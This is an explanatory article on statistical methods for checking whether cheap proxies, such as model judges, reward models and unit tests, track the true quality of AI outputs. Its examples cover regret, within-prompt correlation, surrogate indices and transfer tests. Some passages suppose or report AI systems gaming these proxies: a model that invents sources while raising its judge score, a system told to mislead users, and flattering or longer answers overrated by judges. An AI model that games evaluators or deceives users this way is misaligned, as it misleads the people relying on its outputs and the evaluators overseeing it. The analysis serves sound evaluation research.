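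FrontierCode also tries to reduce both kinds of test error. A language model adapts the tests to the function names in each patch, which should prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Task authors also try to pass the tests with deliberately bad solutions and fail them with valid but unusual ones. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe it in one place as fewer false positives and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds. Some criteria rely on a model judge, so the target has the weaknesses of such judges.

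The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that still combines hidden tests with the maintainers' criteria. Scores from different versions may not be comparable because the tasks and grading may have changed.

### Including test errors in the sweep

Wrong test results limit how well any proxy can track actual fixes, much as noisy ratings do. Suppose that half of all patches pass, that 20% of the passing patches are broken, and that 4% of the failing patches actually work. The first error rate is close to that from Yu and colleagues, and the second is close to METR's. The correlation between passing the tests and actually working is 0.77, so even a proxy that predicted every test result correctly would have an R² of only 0.59 against actual fix success. If 20% of the failing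 patches worked, that R² would drop to 0.36.

An evaluator can measure these error rates by asking engineers to review a random sample of patches without showing them the test results. The sample has to include patches that failed, because reviewing only the passing ones would miss working patches that the tests rejected. It should also cover every agent in the comparison, since an error rate that differs between agents can change their ranking.

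To extend the sweep, the evaluator can recompute R² and regret on the reviewed patches, defining fix success $c_1$ first by the original tests, then by stronger tests, and then by the reviewers' judgement of whether the patch works or is fit to merge. A method that does best only under the original tests may have learned to predict errors in those tests.

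## Testing whether the proxy leads to the right choice

Even with an agreed definition of the target, an evaluator can pick the wrong proxy by comparing R² values or counting correct choices. Neither number measures how much worse a wrong choice is than the right one.

### Rare large mistakes and frequent small ones

Suppose two proxies each choose a model for ten prompts.

| | Wrong choices | Cost of each | Correct choices | Regret |
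|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 90% | 0.050 |
| Proxy 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 60% | 0.008 |

Proxy 1 picks the best model far more often, but its regret is six times as high. Regret is the share of wrong choices multiplied by the average target reward lost per wrong choice, and it helps to report both factors. Four mistakes of 0.02 probably mean the top models were nearly tied, so they don't need fixing. A mistake of 0.50 is a good reason to read that prompt.

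Fit can disagree with regret because most errors never affect the choice. Let $s(x,a)$ be the proxy's estimate for model $a$ on prompt $x$, $a^*$ the best model and $\hat a$ the chosen one. The proxy scores $\hat a$ at least as high as $a^*$, so

$$q(x,a^*) - q(x,\hat a) \le \left[q(x,a^*) - s(x,a^*)\right] + \left[s(x,\hat a) - q(x,\hat a)\right]$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best model plus the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. With 20 models, errors on the other 18 lower R² without adding to the loss. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.02, the loss on any prompt is at most 0.04. A small average error doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the few large errors may fall on the best model and the chosen one.

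Jin and Syrgkanis found that ranking scores and regret favoured different methods in a 24-setting version of their summarisation benchmark, with the smooth target and 20 or 100 randomised labels. Grounded, which corrects a baseline predictor, had the best top-1 and top-3 ranking scores in all 24 settings but the lowest regret in only 6. CVCI had the lowest regret overall. Their explanation is that regret depends heavily on a few serious mistakes, which averaged ranking scores don't distinguish from minor ones.

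The finding is less precise than it looks. The paper doesn't define its two ranking scores. Grounded averages 0.736 on both, which would be odd if "top-3" meant that the best system was among the proxy's first three. In 11 of the 24 settings, the winner's regret was less than 0.001 below the runner-up's, so the count of six could easily have been somewhat higher or lower.

Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. If a proxy makes a serious mistake on one prompt in 50, a test on ten prompts has an 82% chance of including none of those mistakes. The evaluator needs about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and re-splitting the same 48 articles adds no new prompts.

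### Differences between prompts and within them

A pooled correlation covers all outputs for all prompts at once. Like an R² over all summaries, it can be high just because the proxy recognises which prompts are hard. Take two models and four prompts:

| Prompt | Target, A | Target, B | Proxy, A | Proxy, B | Proxy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Right |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Wrong |
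| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Wrong |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Right |

The pooled correlation is 0.97, yet the proxy does no better than a coin toss. To measure what matters for the choice, the evaluator subtracts each prompt's average from both sets of scores, as with R², and then correlates what is left. With $y_{xa}$ for the target reward, $s_{xa}$ for the proxy reward and bars for a prompt's averages, the *within-prompt correlation* is

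$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_{x,a}(s_{xa}-\bar s_x)(y_{xa}-\bar y_x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{x,a}(s_{xa}-\bar s_x)^2\,\sum_{x,a}(y_{xa}-\bar y_x)^2}}$$

In the example it is exactly zero.

The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of this number and the correlation between prompt averages. If differences between prompts make up a share $B_s$ of the proxy's variance and $B_y$ of the target's, then

$$r = \sqrt{B_s B_y}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-B_s)(1-B_y)}\;r_{\text{within}}$$

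In Landesberg's best-of-four study, the pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. By the formula, the judge's ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt contributes only 0.06 of the 0.47. The judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

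Calibration, which learns a map from proxy scores to expected target scores, doesn't fix this. Landesberg tried it on five judges with maps that could only rise as the judge's score rose. The pooled correlation improved by about 23% on average, but the gain from choosing by the calibrated scores was practically unchanged. A rising map can correct the size of the scores, but it can't reverse the order of two responses to the same prompt.

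Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave the same score to both responses in two thirds of same-prompt pairs, which left the choice between them to chance. Landesberg also had the judge compare 7,000 pairs directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge's choices captured 61% of the possible improvement over random picking, compared with 21% using separate scores. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. But in a stricter best-of-four test that counted the cost of every comparison, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Evaluators who want to switch to comparisons should test them with the number of candidate responses that the real system will use.

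The choice of candidates can change the result even more than the scoring method. When Landesberg added the unhelpful responses to the main test, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured improvement from 21% to 67%, though the judge was no better at telling good responses apart. In a small pilot on 24 prompts with four responses from a single model, the pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge captured 2% of the possible improvement. That is too few prompts to trust the 2%, but many systems choose among several responses from one model, so this case deserves a larger test.

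### How much a within-prompt correlation is worth

Landesberg calls the captured share of the possible improvement "recovery". It equals one minus the normalised regret from the coding benchmark, so 0% is as good as choosing at random and 100% is a perfect choice.

If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, recovery approximately equals the within-prompt correlation. An output whose proxy score is $z$ standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected target reward $r_{\text{within}} \times z$ standard deviations above average. The highest of four proxy scores is about 1.03 standard deviations above average, so choosing by the proxy gains $1.03 \times r_{\text{within}}$ standard deviations of target reward, while choosing by the target itself would gain 1.03. The ratio is $r_{\text{within}}$ for any number of candidates, so a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 should bring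 about 40% of the possible improvement.

Landesberg's results for five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts fit this quite well:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

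The within-prompt correlation is always within six points of the recovery, while the pooled correlation is 11 to 23 points too high. However, the pooled correlation ranks the five judges correctly, and the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Someone could therefore have used the pooled correlation to pick the best of these judges, but they would have expected the judge to help more than it did.

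### Agreement on outputs and agreement on models

Choosing one model for all prompts is a different problem, because averaging each model's scores mostly removes random errors on single outputs but leaves errors that favour one model.

Suppose that model A is better than model B by 0.03 on average. Judge 1 makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.30 on every output. Judge 2's random errors have a standard deviation of only 0.05, but it also scores B 0.05 too high because of B's confident style. Judge 2 is much more accurate on any single output, but over 1,000 prompts, Judge 1 ranks A first about 99% of the time, while Judge 2 practically always ranks B first. Adding prompts makes Judge 1 more reliable but doesn't correct Judge 2's ranking.

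A judge can rank models accurately even if it often disagrees with individual human votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models and model judges against 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. One GPT-4o judge agreed with 68% of the individual votes, but its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the votes. A Gemini 1.5 Pro judge agreed with slightly fewer votes than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge (63% against 65%), but its ranking was closer to the one from the votes (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.85).

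Large benchmarks can fail the way Judge 2 does. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) averaged five standard benchmarks with about 21,000 questions in total. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.15 with a helpfulness ranking. Adding more questions of the same kind would not have fixed this, because there were already enough to remove nearly all random error. When they learned a weight for each question from other models' results, the correlation rose to 0.71. The helpfulness ranking came from a reward model, not people, so the exact figures matter less than the large difference between them.

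### Which measurements predict the results of training

Developers also use reward models to train language models. A full training run for every candidate reward model is expensive, so they want a cheaper way to predict how the trained model will turn out. They usually use ranking accuracy, often just called accuracy. Three studies have checked whether it predicts actual training results.

| Study | Reward models compared | How they used them | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
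|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, trained for the study | Best-of-n, PPO | 0.75, 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, publicly available | DPO | 0.77 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6, publicly available | Best-of-16, PPO | 0.26, 0.37 |

(PPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes responses and learns from their scores. DPO trains the model on fixed pairs of better and worse responses.)

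Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used an artificial setting so that they would know the target reward exactly. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn served as the target, with the others as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how much it improved as a share of the improvement from optimising directly against the target. This share is again the recovery, and they call the shortfall "policy regret".

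Accuracy predicted the results moderately well, but proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results. That shouldn't happen if a proxy's errors are just normally distributed noise. In that case, accuracy and within-prompt correlation determine each other:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos(r_{\text{within}})}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 60% would correspond to a correlation of 0.31, and an accuracy of 70% to 0.59. The best-of-n recovery would be the same as the correlation in each case. Wen and colleagues worked out the expected relationship under the same assumption and found clear outliers. This is probably because, as in the ten-prompt example, accuracy counts every mistake equally even though some mistakes reduce the target reward far more than others.

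Accuracy also predicted best-of-n results better when the test prompts resembled the prompts used for best-of-n. For best-of-n on maths prompts, the correlation with results was 0.61 for accuracy on maths and 0.29 for accuracy on chat. Labelling five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, computes 12 measurements over 12 domains, using the Arena votes and another 2,555 prompts whose answers a program can check. To find out which measurements predict people's judgments, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they paired the response it scored highest on each prompt with a random lower-ranked one, and trained a copy of Llama on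 those pairs. They then ran the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days, with a few models that hadn't had this training for comparison, and collected 12,190 votes.

The choice of reward model affected the results substantially. The best copy scored 1216 on the Arena's scale, against 1178 for the untrained Llama, and four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model. A reward model's accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. Its accuracy in ranking the 20 Arena models had almost no correlation with the scores, which makes sense because each training pair contained two responses from the same model to the same prompt.

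Frick and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench, an older and widely used set of comparisons, correlated negatively with the scores, whereas Wen and colleagues found a positive correlation. The choice of reward models helps explain the difference. Frick and colleagues picked models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation for the benchmark to explain. Wen and colleagues trained models that ranged widely in quality and differed mainly in how many of their training labels were wrong.

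The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.95. Accuracy also ranked first among more than 70 combinations of measurement and domain, which makes it more likely that its high correlation is partly due to chance. Frick and colleagues also point out that they tested only one base model and one training method.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow one person's preferences. Each of its 2,830 comparisons pairs a response that meets a particular user's criteria with one that deliberately avoids them. Human annotators rated both responses highly for general quality, but on the user's criteria they gave the first about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model was 76% accurate in its best domain. In the main test, however, the reward models did not see the user's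 history, so their accuracy largely reflects how often personal criteria coincide with general taste.

They then used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model and to train it with PPO. A judge model scored the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 don't support their conclusion that the benchmark faithfully predicts these results. With six reward models, unrelated rankings typically have correlations between about -0.45 and 0.45. The narrow confidence intervals they report are for each reward model's accuracy and don't show that the correlations are precise.

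They also report values of about 0.92 on NDCG, a ranking score that gives more weight to the top places. These values are less impressive than they look, because an older benchmark had an NDCG of 0.66 with a rank correlation of only 0.03. The new benchmark beat both older ones on every measure, but it had the advantage of using the same kind of personal criteria as the final scoring.

### Choosing the statistic by the decision

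The safest test is to replay the decision on data labelled with the target reward. The evaluator uses the proxy to pick an option, exactly as in real use, and compares that option's target reward with those of the best available option and a random one.

| Decision | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of several outputs for a prompt | Recovery, on candidates like those in real use |
| Pick a model for each prompt | Recommendation regret, with the share of wrong choices and their average cost |
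| Pick one model for all prompts | The loss in average target reward, $\max_a \mu(a) - \mu(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ has the highest average proxy score |
| Publish a leaderboard | Rank correlation between the models' average proxy and target rewards |
| Pick a reward model for training | Within-prompt accuracy on prompts like those in training, then a small training run |

The second and third rows can give different results on the same data. In the four-prompt example, the proxy's choices have a regret of 0.05, but models A and B both average 0.5, so someone choosing one model for all prompts loses nothing by picking either. An evaluator making that kind of choice should also check the proxy's average error for each of the leading models, because a single comparison between two models can be correct by chance.

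Of the decisions in the table, only training can't be tested on stored outputs, because the trained model will write new ones. You can use accuracy to shortlist reward models, but the evidence covers nine reward models in one study and six in another, which is too little to justify choosing the final one without any training runs.

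## Testing whether the fit holds for a new model

A high R² and low regret apply only to the models that supplied the labels. When a new model comes out, the evaluator soon has plenty of proxy scores for it but no target scores, and reusing the old calibration unchanged is risky. For example, the Center for AI Safety's judge gave two newer agents more than twice the success rate that human evaluators did.

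### Why a good calibration can fail

The simplest reason for the fit to fail on a new model is a change in style. Landesberg and Narayan point out that a new model can answer the same prompts differently, for example at greater length. If the judge overrates long answers and the old models rarely wrote them, the old labels contain almost no evidence of the problem.

Calibration can also fail when the judge treats every model alike. Suppose the judge gives a high mark to 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, whichever model wrote them, and half of the old model's answers are good. Among the old model's answers, 80% of those with a high mark are good and 20% of those with a low mark are, so the calibration turns a high mark into 0.8 and a low mark into 0.2. Now a better model arrives, with 80% good answers. The judge gives high marks to 68% of them, and the calibrated estimate is

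$$0.68 \times 0.8 + 0.32 \times 0.2 = 0.61$$

This estimate is 19 points too low. The map depends on the old model's quality, so it biases every new model's estimate towards the old average and underestimates the models that improve most.

Landesberg and Narayan measured this effect on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. In the test data, people preferred the first answer in about 51% of pairs. The estimates were 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration pairs had that label, and 14 points too high when 70% did. A correction that Rogan and Gladen introduced in 1978 for medical screening tests avoids this problem by using the judge's two error rates directly. In the example, it gives $(0.68 - 0.2)/(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.80$, the right answer. It still assumes that the error rates stay the same for the new model. It is also much less precise, with intervals nine times as wide as those from calibration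 when the balance of labels matched.

### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. The outcomes they care about can take years to observe, so they often use a *surrogate end point*, a quicker measurement that stands in for the true outcome. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make the true outcome worse even when the treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome. They named this the *surrogate paradox*, and it can occur even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed.

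The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a surrogate can mislead. It tested whether using drugs to suppress the extra heartbeats that some patients have after a heart attack would reduce sudden deaths. According to *Mortality and morbidity in patients receiving encainide, flecainide, or placebo* (1991), the investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so everyone in the trial had already done well on the proxy. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The investigators did not know why more patients died on the drugs (*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1991). This is the surrogate paradox only if having fewer extra beats itself improves survival, which the trial could not establish.

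The same thing can happen with a model judge. Suppose more detailed answers are better and the judge rewards detail. A new model writes more detailed answers, which adds 0.05 to their target reward, but it also invents some of its sources, which subtracts 0.12. If the judge does not check sources, the proxy reward rises while the target reward falls by 0.07. Evidence that detail improves answers would not reveal this problem, because inventing sources lowers the target reward without changing anything the judge measures.

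### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) develops a way to estimate long-term effects by combining several short-term outcomes into one prediction. In a California job-training experiment, employment over the first six quarters could be used in place of employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than it would have been using the actual nine-year outcome.

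Let $S$ be the short-term outcomes, $X$ what the researcher knows about a person beforehand, and $Y$ the long-term outcome. The *surrogate index* is the expected long-term outcome given the other two, which the researcher learns from older data:

$$f(s,x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

The researcher then averages $f$ over the people who received the treatment and compares the result with the average for those who did not. In AI evaluation, $X$ is the prompt, $S$ is the judge's score, $Y$ is the target reward, and the treatment is the choice of model.

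*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind the method. Nothing hidden may influence who receives the treatment, which is easy to arrange here because the evaluator can run every model on the same prompts. The other two are harder to satisfy:

- *Surrogacy*: once you know the prompt and the judge's score, knowing which model wrote the answer tells you nothing more about its target reward.
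- *Comparability*: the relationship between score and target is the same in the old labelled data as in the new data.

Surrogacy fails in the example with the 80% and 20% error rates, because an answer marked high is good 80% of the time if the old model wrote it and 94% of the time if the new one did. Jin and Syrgkanis make a milder assumption of the same kind, that the model affects the rating only through its output. Their assumption conditions on the whole output, whereas a judge's score reduces the output to one number.

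*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) points out that nobody can check the surrogacy condition directly if the data never contain the treatment and the long-term outcome together, and that the condition often fails in practice. Researchers waiting for nine years of employment records mostly have to assume it holds. An AI evaluator is in a better position to check it, because the target reward of a new model's answers is available today, though expensive.

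### Causal Judge Evaluation, step by step

In the January 2026 version of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan learn a surrogate index from one model, apply it to others, and collect a few target labels for each new model to test whether the index still works.

1. **Collect calibration labels.** Run an existing model on all the prompts and score every response with the cheap judge. Get reference labels, meaning scores from the expensive source, for a random 5% to 25% of them.
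2. **Fit the map.** Isotonic regression finds the curve that never falls as the judge's score rises and has the smallest squared error. Suppose four responses, in order of judge score, have labels of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. The middle two are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average and predicts 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8. The overall average stays at 0.6. Landesberg and Narayan recommend first combining the judge's score with the response's length, to correct for the judge's bias towards long answers.
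3. **Score the new model.** Run it on the same prompts, apply the judge and the map, and average the results. One response per prompt is enough, since the aim is the model's overall average and not the cached target of any single prompt.
4. **Test the transfer.** Get reference labels for a random sample of the new model's responses (they suggest 50 to 200) and compute each residual, $\varepsilon = y - f(s,x)$. A t-test then checks whether the mean residual differs from zero.
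5. **Decide.** If the model passes, reuse the map. If it fails, refit the map with labels from that model, or decline to report a level for it.

The *transfer test* in step 4 rests on a simple identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(S,X)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\varepsilon]$$

The mean residual equals the error in the new model's estimated level, whatever caused it. If the map is accurate, surrogacy and comparability together imply a mean residual of zero, but the mean can also be zero without them. Adding the measured mean residual to the estimate would correct the average. Prediction-powered estimates are based on this idea, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer to refit the map.

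They also check whether the new model's scores fall within the range used to fit the map. An isotonic map is flat beyond that range, so it gives an exceptionally good answer the same value as the best old ones. If more than 5% of the new model's scores fall outside the range and the map is flat there, they report only the model's rank.

### Results on 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system told to confuse and mislead the user. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano was the judge.

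They varied the number of prompts from 500 to about 5,000 and the labelled share from 5% to 100%, with 50 random seeds for each combination. These are averages over all the combinations:

| Method | Typical error in level | Pairs of systems in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Isotonic map | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Isotonic map with response length | 0.026 | 94.4% |
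| Reweighted old outputs, calibrated | 0.025 | 47.1% |

(The errors in level leave out the unhelpful system, and the rankings include it.)

Calibration made the levels far more accurate but barely improved the ranking, and most of the improvement came from adding response length. The 94.4% is also inflated by easy pairs. Of the ten pairs among the five systems, four include the unhelpful system, which any reasonable judge should put last. If every method got those four right, the accuracy on the other six was about 85% for raw scores and 91% for the best calibration.

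Using all the prompts and labelling 5% of them gave 99% accuracy. This cost $4.05 in total, compared with $55 for labelling every response from every system.

Confidence intervals computed from the raw scores missed the true value in all 50 seeds. The intervals were narrow because the sampling error of an average over 1,000 prompts is only about 0.005, but the estimates at their centres were typically off by 0.083. Calibrating the scores doesn't fix the intervals if the evaluator treats the calibration map as exact. Such intervals contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, because a map fitted to 50 labels is uncertain. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance. Refitting the map on each bootstrap resample and correcting the estimate with the labelled residuals brought coverage to about 95%.

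The three ordinary systems passed the transfer test. The unhelpful one failed with a mean residual of −0.31, which means the map overrated it by that much on average. Landesberg and Narayan say that it still ranks last, with a corrected score of about 0.48 against roughly 0.75 for the others. The 0.48 is presumably the score before correction, because a corrected score of 0.48 would mean an uncorrected one of 0.79, which would have ranked the system first and made 90% ranking accuracy impossible.

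This test is fairly easy. Evaluators can detect a deliberately misleading model with fewer than 50 labels, and the systems that passed were two variants of the base model and a larger related model. Testing a new release from another developer would have been more informative.

### A code experiment where a constant would have passed

In a smaller experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used 257 short Python problems, with unit tests as the target and GPT-4o mini as the judge. They calibrated on GPT-4o and tested four other systems.

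| System | Share passing the tests | Mean residual | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (calibration) | 87.4% | | |
| GPT-4o, expert prompt | 87.2% | | Passed |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 87.4% | | Passed |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.9% | −0.065 | Failed |
| Deliberately buggy system | 56.0% | −0.280 | Failed |

They attribute GPT-4o mini's failure to self-preference, since it was judging its own programs, but the residuals suggest a more basic problem. Adding 6.5 points to GPT-4o mini's pass rate gives a calibrated estimate of 87.4%, the same as GPT-4o's actual rate, and the buggy system's estimate is 84.0%. The proxy gave nearly the same score to systems whose true pass rates ranged from 56% to 87%. It failed for the two systems that were worse than GPT-4o and passed only for the two that happened to be as good.

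Predicting 87.4% for every system, without looking at any code, would have produced the same passes and failures. An evaluator should run the transfer test on this constant prediction too. If the constant also passes, the new model is about as good as the old one, and the proxy's pass does not show whether it would have detected a difference.

### Why reweighting old outputs failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate new models without running them, using only the base model's logged responses. The idea is to give more weight to responses that the new model would be more likely to write:

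$$W_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(m_i \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{old}}(m_i \mid x_i)}$$

The weighted average of the calibrated scores then estimates the new model's value. The usual check on such weights is the *effective sample size*, which estimates how many equally weighted responses would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}{\sum_i W_i^2}$$

For the systems that differed from the base model, the effective sample size was below 1% of the log, so a few responses dominated each estimate. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights by making them depend only on the judge's score. Although this raised the effective sample size above 80%, the ranking was still no better than chance.

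Smoothing probably removed the information along with the noise. If every weight were 1, the effective sample size would be 100% and every new model would get the base model's score. Estimates close to the base model's score would also explain the small errors in level in the results table, because the ordinary systems really were close to each other.

Reweighting cannot make up for responses that the old model never wrote. To check for this problem, Landesberg and Narayan compute how improbable each logged response is under the new model, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words). They set a cutoff that 90% of the new model's own responses fall within, and call a logged response typical if it also falls within it. The *coverage* of the log is the share of its responses that are typical, and they advise against reweighting when coverage is below 70%. It was 80% for the copy with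 a different seed, 49% for the different system prompt, 26% for the unhelpful system and 19% for the larger Llama.

Coverage $\beta$ enters a lower bound on the standard error of any estimate that reweights $n$ logged responses:

$$\text{SE} \ge \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{0.9}{\sqrt \beta} \times \sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the target, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models spread their responses within the typical region. For the larger Llama, low coverage by itself would only double the standard error, but the total inflation was 24-fold. The system with the different prompt had much better coverage, but its inflation was worse, at 61-fold. Low coverage is a good reason not to reweight, but reweighting can still be unsafe when coverage is high.

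Long responses make the problem much worse. If the new model is on average 3% more likely than the old one to write each token of a typical 300-token answer, it is about 7,000 times more likely to write the whole answer. In a simulation with exact probabilities, coverage fell from above 80% at 25 tokens to below 1% at 400 tokens for all but the smallest differences between models. The real experiment also had unreliable probabilities. Even the copy of the base model had an effective sample size of 26% before smoothing, when it should have been close to 100%. Running the new model on the prompts avoids both problems and usually costs little.

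### How much a pass proves

A model passes the transfer test if the evaluator detects no error in the proxy, so with few labels it can pass even when the error is large. Suppose that 25 labelled responses have a mean residual of 0.03 and that the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25. The standard error is $0.25/\sqrt{25} = 0.05$, so the mean is less than one standard error from zero and the model passes. But the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.13, so the proxy could be underrating the model by 13 points.

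| Labels | 95% interval around the mean residual | Bias the test would catch 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.10 | 0.15 |
| 50 | ±0.07 | 0.10 |
| 100 | ±0.05 | 0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.035 | 0.05 |
| 600 | ±0.02 | 0.03 |

Pass-or-fail targets need even more labels because they vary more. In the code experiment, the standard deviation of GPT-4o mini's residuals would be about 0.39. A test with 50 labels would detect the bias of 0.065 only about one time in five, and a test with 200 labels would detect it about two times in three. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels, which is enough to expose a system like the deliberately unhelpful one but can easily miss a bias large enough to change a ranking.

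Correcting for several tests makes each one even easier to pass. With four systems, the threshold for calling a result a failure dropped from a p-value of 0.05 to 0.0125. This correction is the standard way to avoid false alarms, but here missing a bias is worse, because it puts a wrong number in the results, whereas a false alarm only wastes some labels.

Larger samples also reduce the savings. At the prices in the Arena experiment, 600 labels for each of the four new systems would cost $5.28, more than the rest of the evaluation.

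### Equivalence testing

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest acceptable bias, then assumes the bias is at least that large unless the data show otherwise. Drug regulators use the same approach to decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original.

The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a bias of $-\delta$ or lower and one against $+\delta$ or higher. Passing both at the 5% level is the same as having the whole 90% interval inside the margin:

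$$-\delta < \bar\varepsilon - t_{0.95}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\varepsilon + t_{0.95}\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt n} < \delta$$

With a margin of 0.05, the example with 25 labels no longer passes, because its 90% interval runs from −0.06 to 0.12. A mean residual of 0.01 from 300 labels passes, because its interval runs from −0.01 to 0.03. The same residual from 5,000 labels would also pass, but it would fail the ordinary test because it would differ significantly from zero, even though few evaluators would care about an error of one point.

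| 90% interval for the mean residual | What to do |
|---|---|
| Entirely inside the margin | Reuse the map |
| Entirely outside the margin | Refit the map, or decline to report a level |
| Partly inside | Collect more labels, or decline to report a level |

If the true bias is zero, the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 0.25, the test requires about 215 labels for a margin of 0.05 and 1,340 for a margin of 0.02. A true bias of 0.02 would double the first figure to about 430. The 600 labels that give an interval of ±0.02 are not enough to show that the bias is below 0.02, because even an unbiased proxy would pass that test only one time in four.

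The margin should depend on the decision. If each of two models may have a bias of up to 0.02, the measured gap between them can be wrong by up to 0.04. An evaluator who only wants to rank the two can instead test the difference between their mean residuals, since an error that both share doesn't affect the order.

These calculations treat the map as fixed. A map fitted to 50 labels can easily be off by 0.03 or 0.04 on average, even for the model it was fitted on, so a new model may fail the test because the map is poor rather than because the model behaves differently. Landesberg and Narayan recommend including this uncertainty in the interval by refitting the map with parts of the calibration sample left out.

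### Errors that the mean residual hides

The mean residual can be zero because opposite errors cancel out. Suppose the proxy underrates a new model by 0.10 on coding prompts and overrates it by 0.10 on writing prompts. If the test sample is half coding and half writing, the mean residual is zero and the model passes the test. A company that uses the model for 80% coding and 20% writing will find that its average target reward is 0.06 higher than the estimate, and anyone choosing a model separately for each kind of task will be misled on both.

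Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the responses into ten groups by score and checking the residuals in each. This is sensible but needs far more labels. Splitting 250 labels into ten groups leaves 25 in each, which is only enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.10. It is more realistic to choose two or three groups that matter for the decision, such as coding and writing, and label a full sample for each.

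The residuals also measure errors only relative to the reference labels. In the Arena experiment, those labels came from GPT-5, and the judge was another OpenAI model with the same instructions. If both overrate flattering answers, the residuals will be close to zero and a flattering model will pass. Landesberg and Narayan use flattery to motivate their method, but this experiment could not show whether the method detects it. They say that in real use the labels would normally come from people or business results, and they leave the choice of reference outside their framework.

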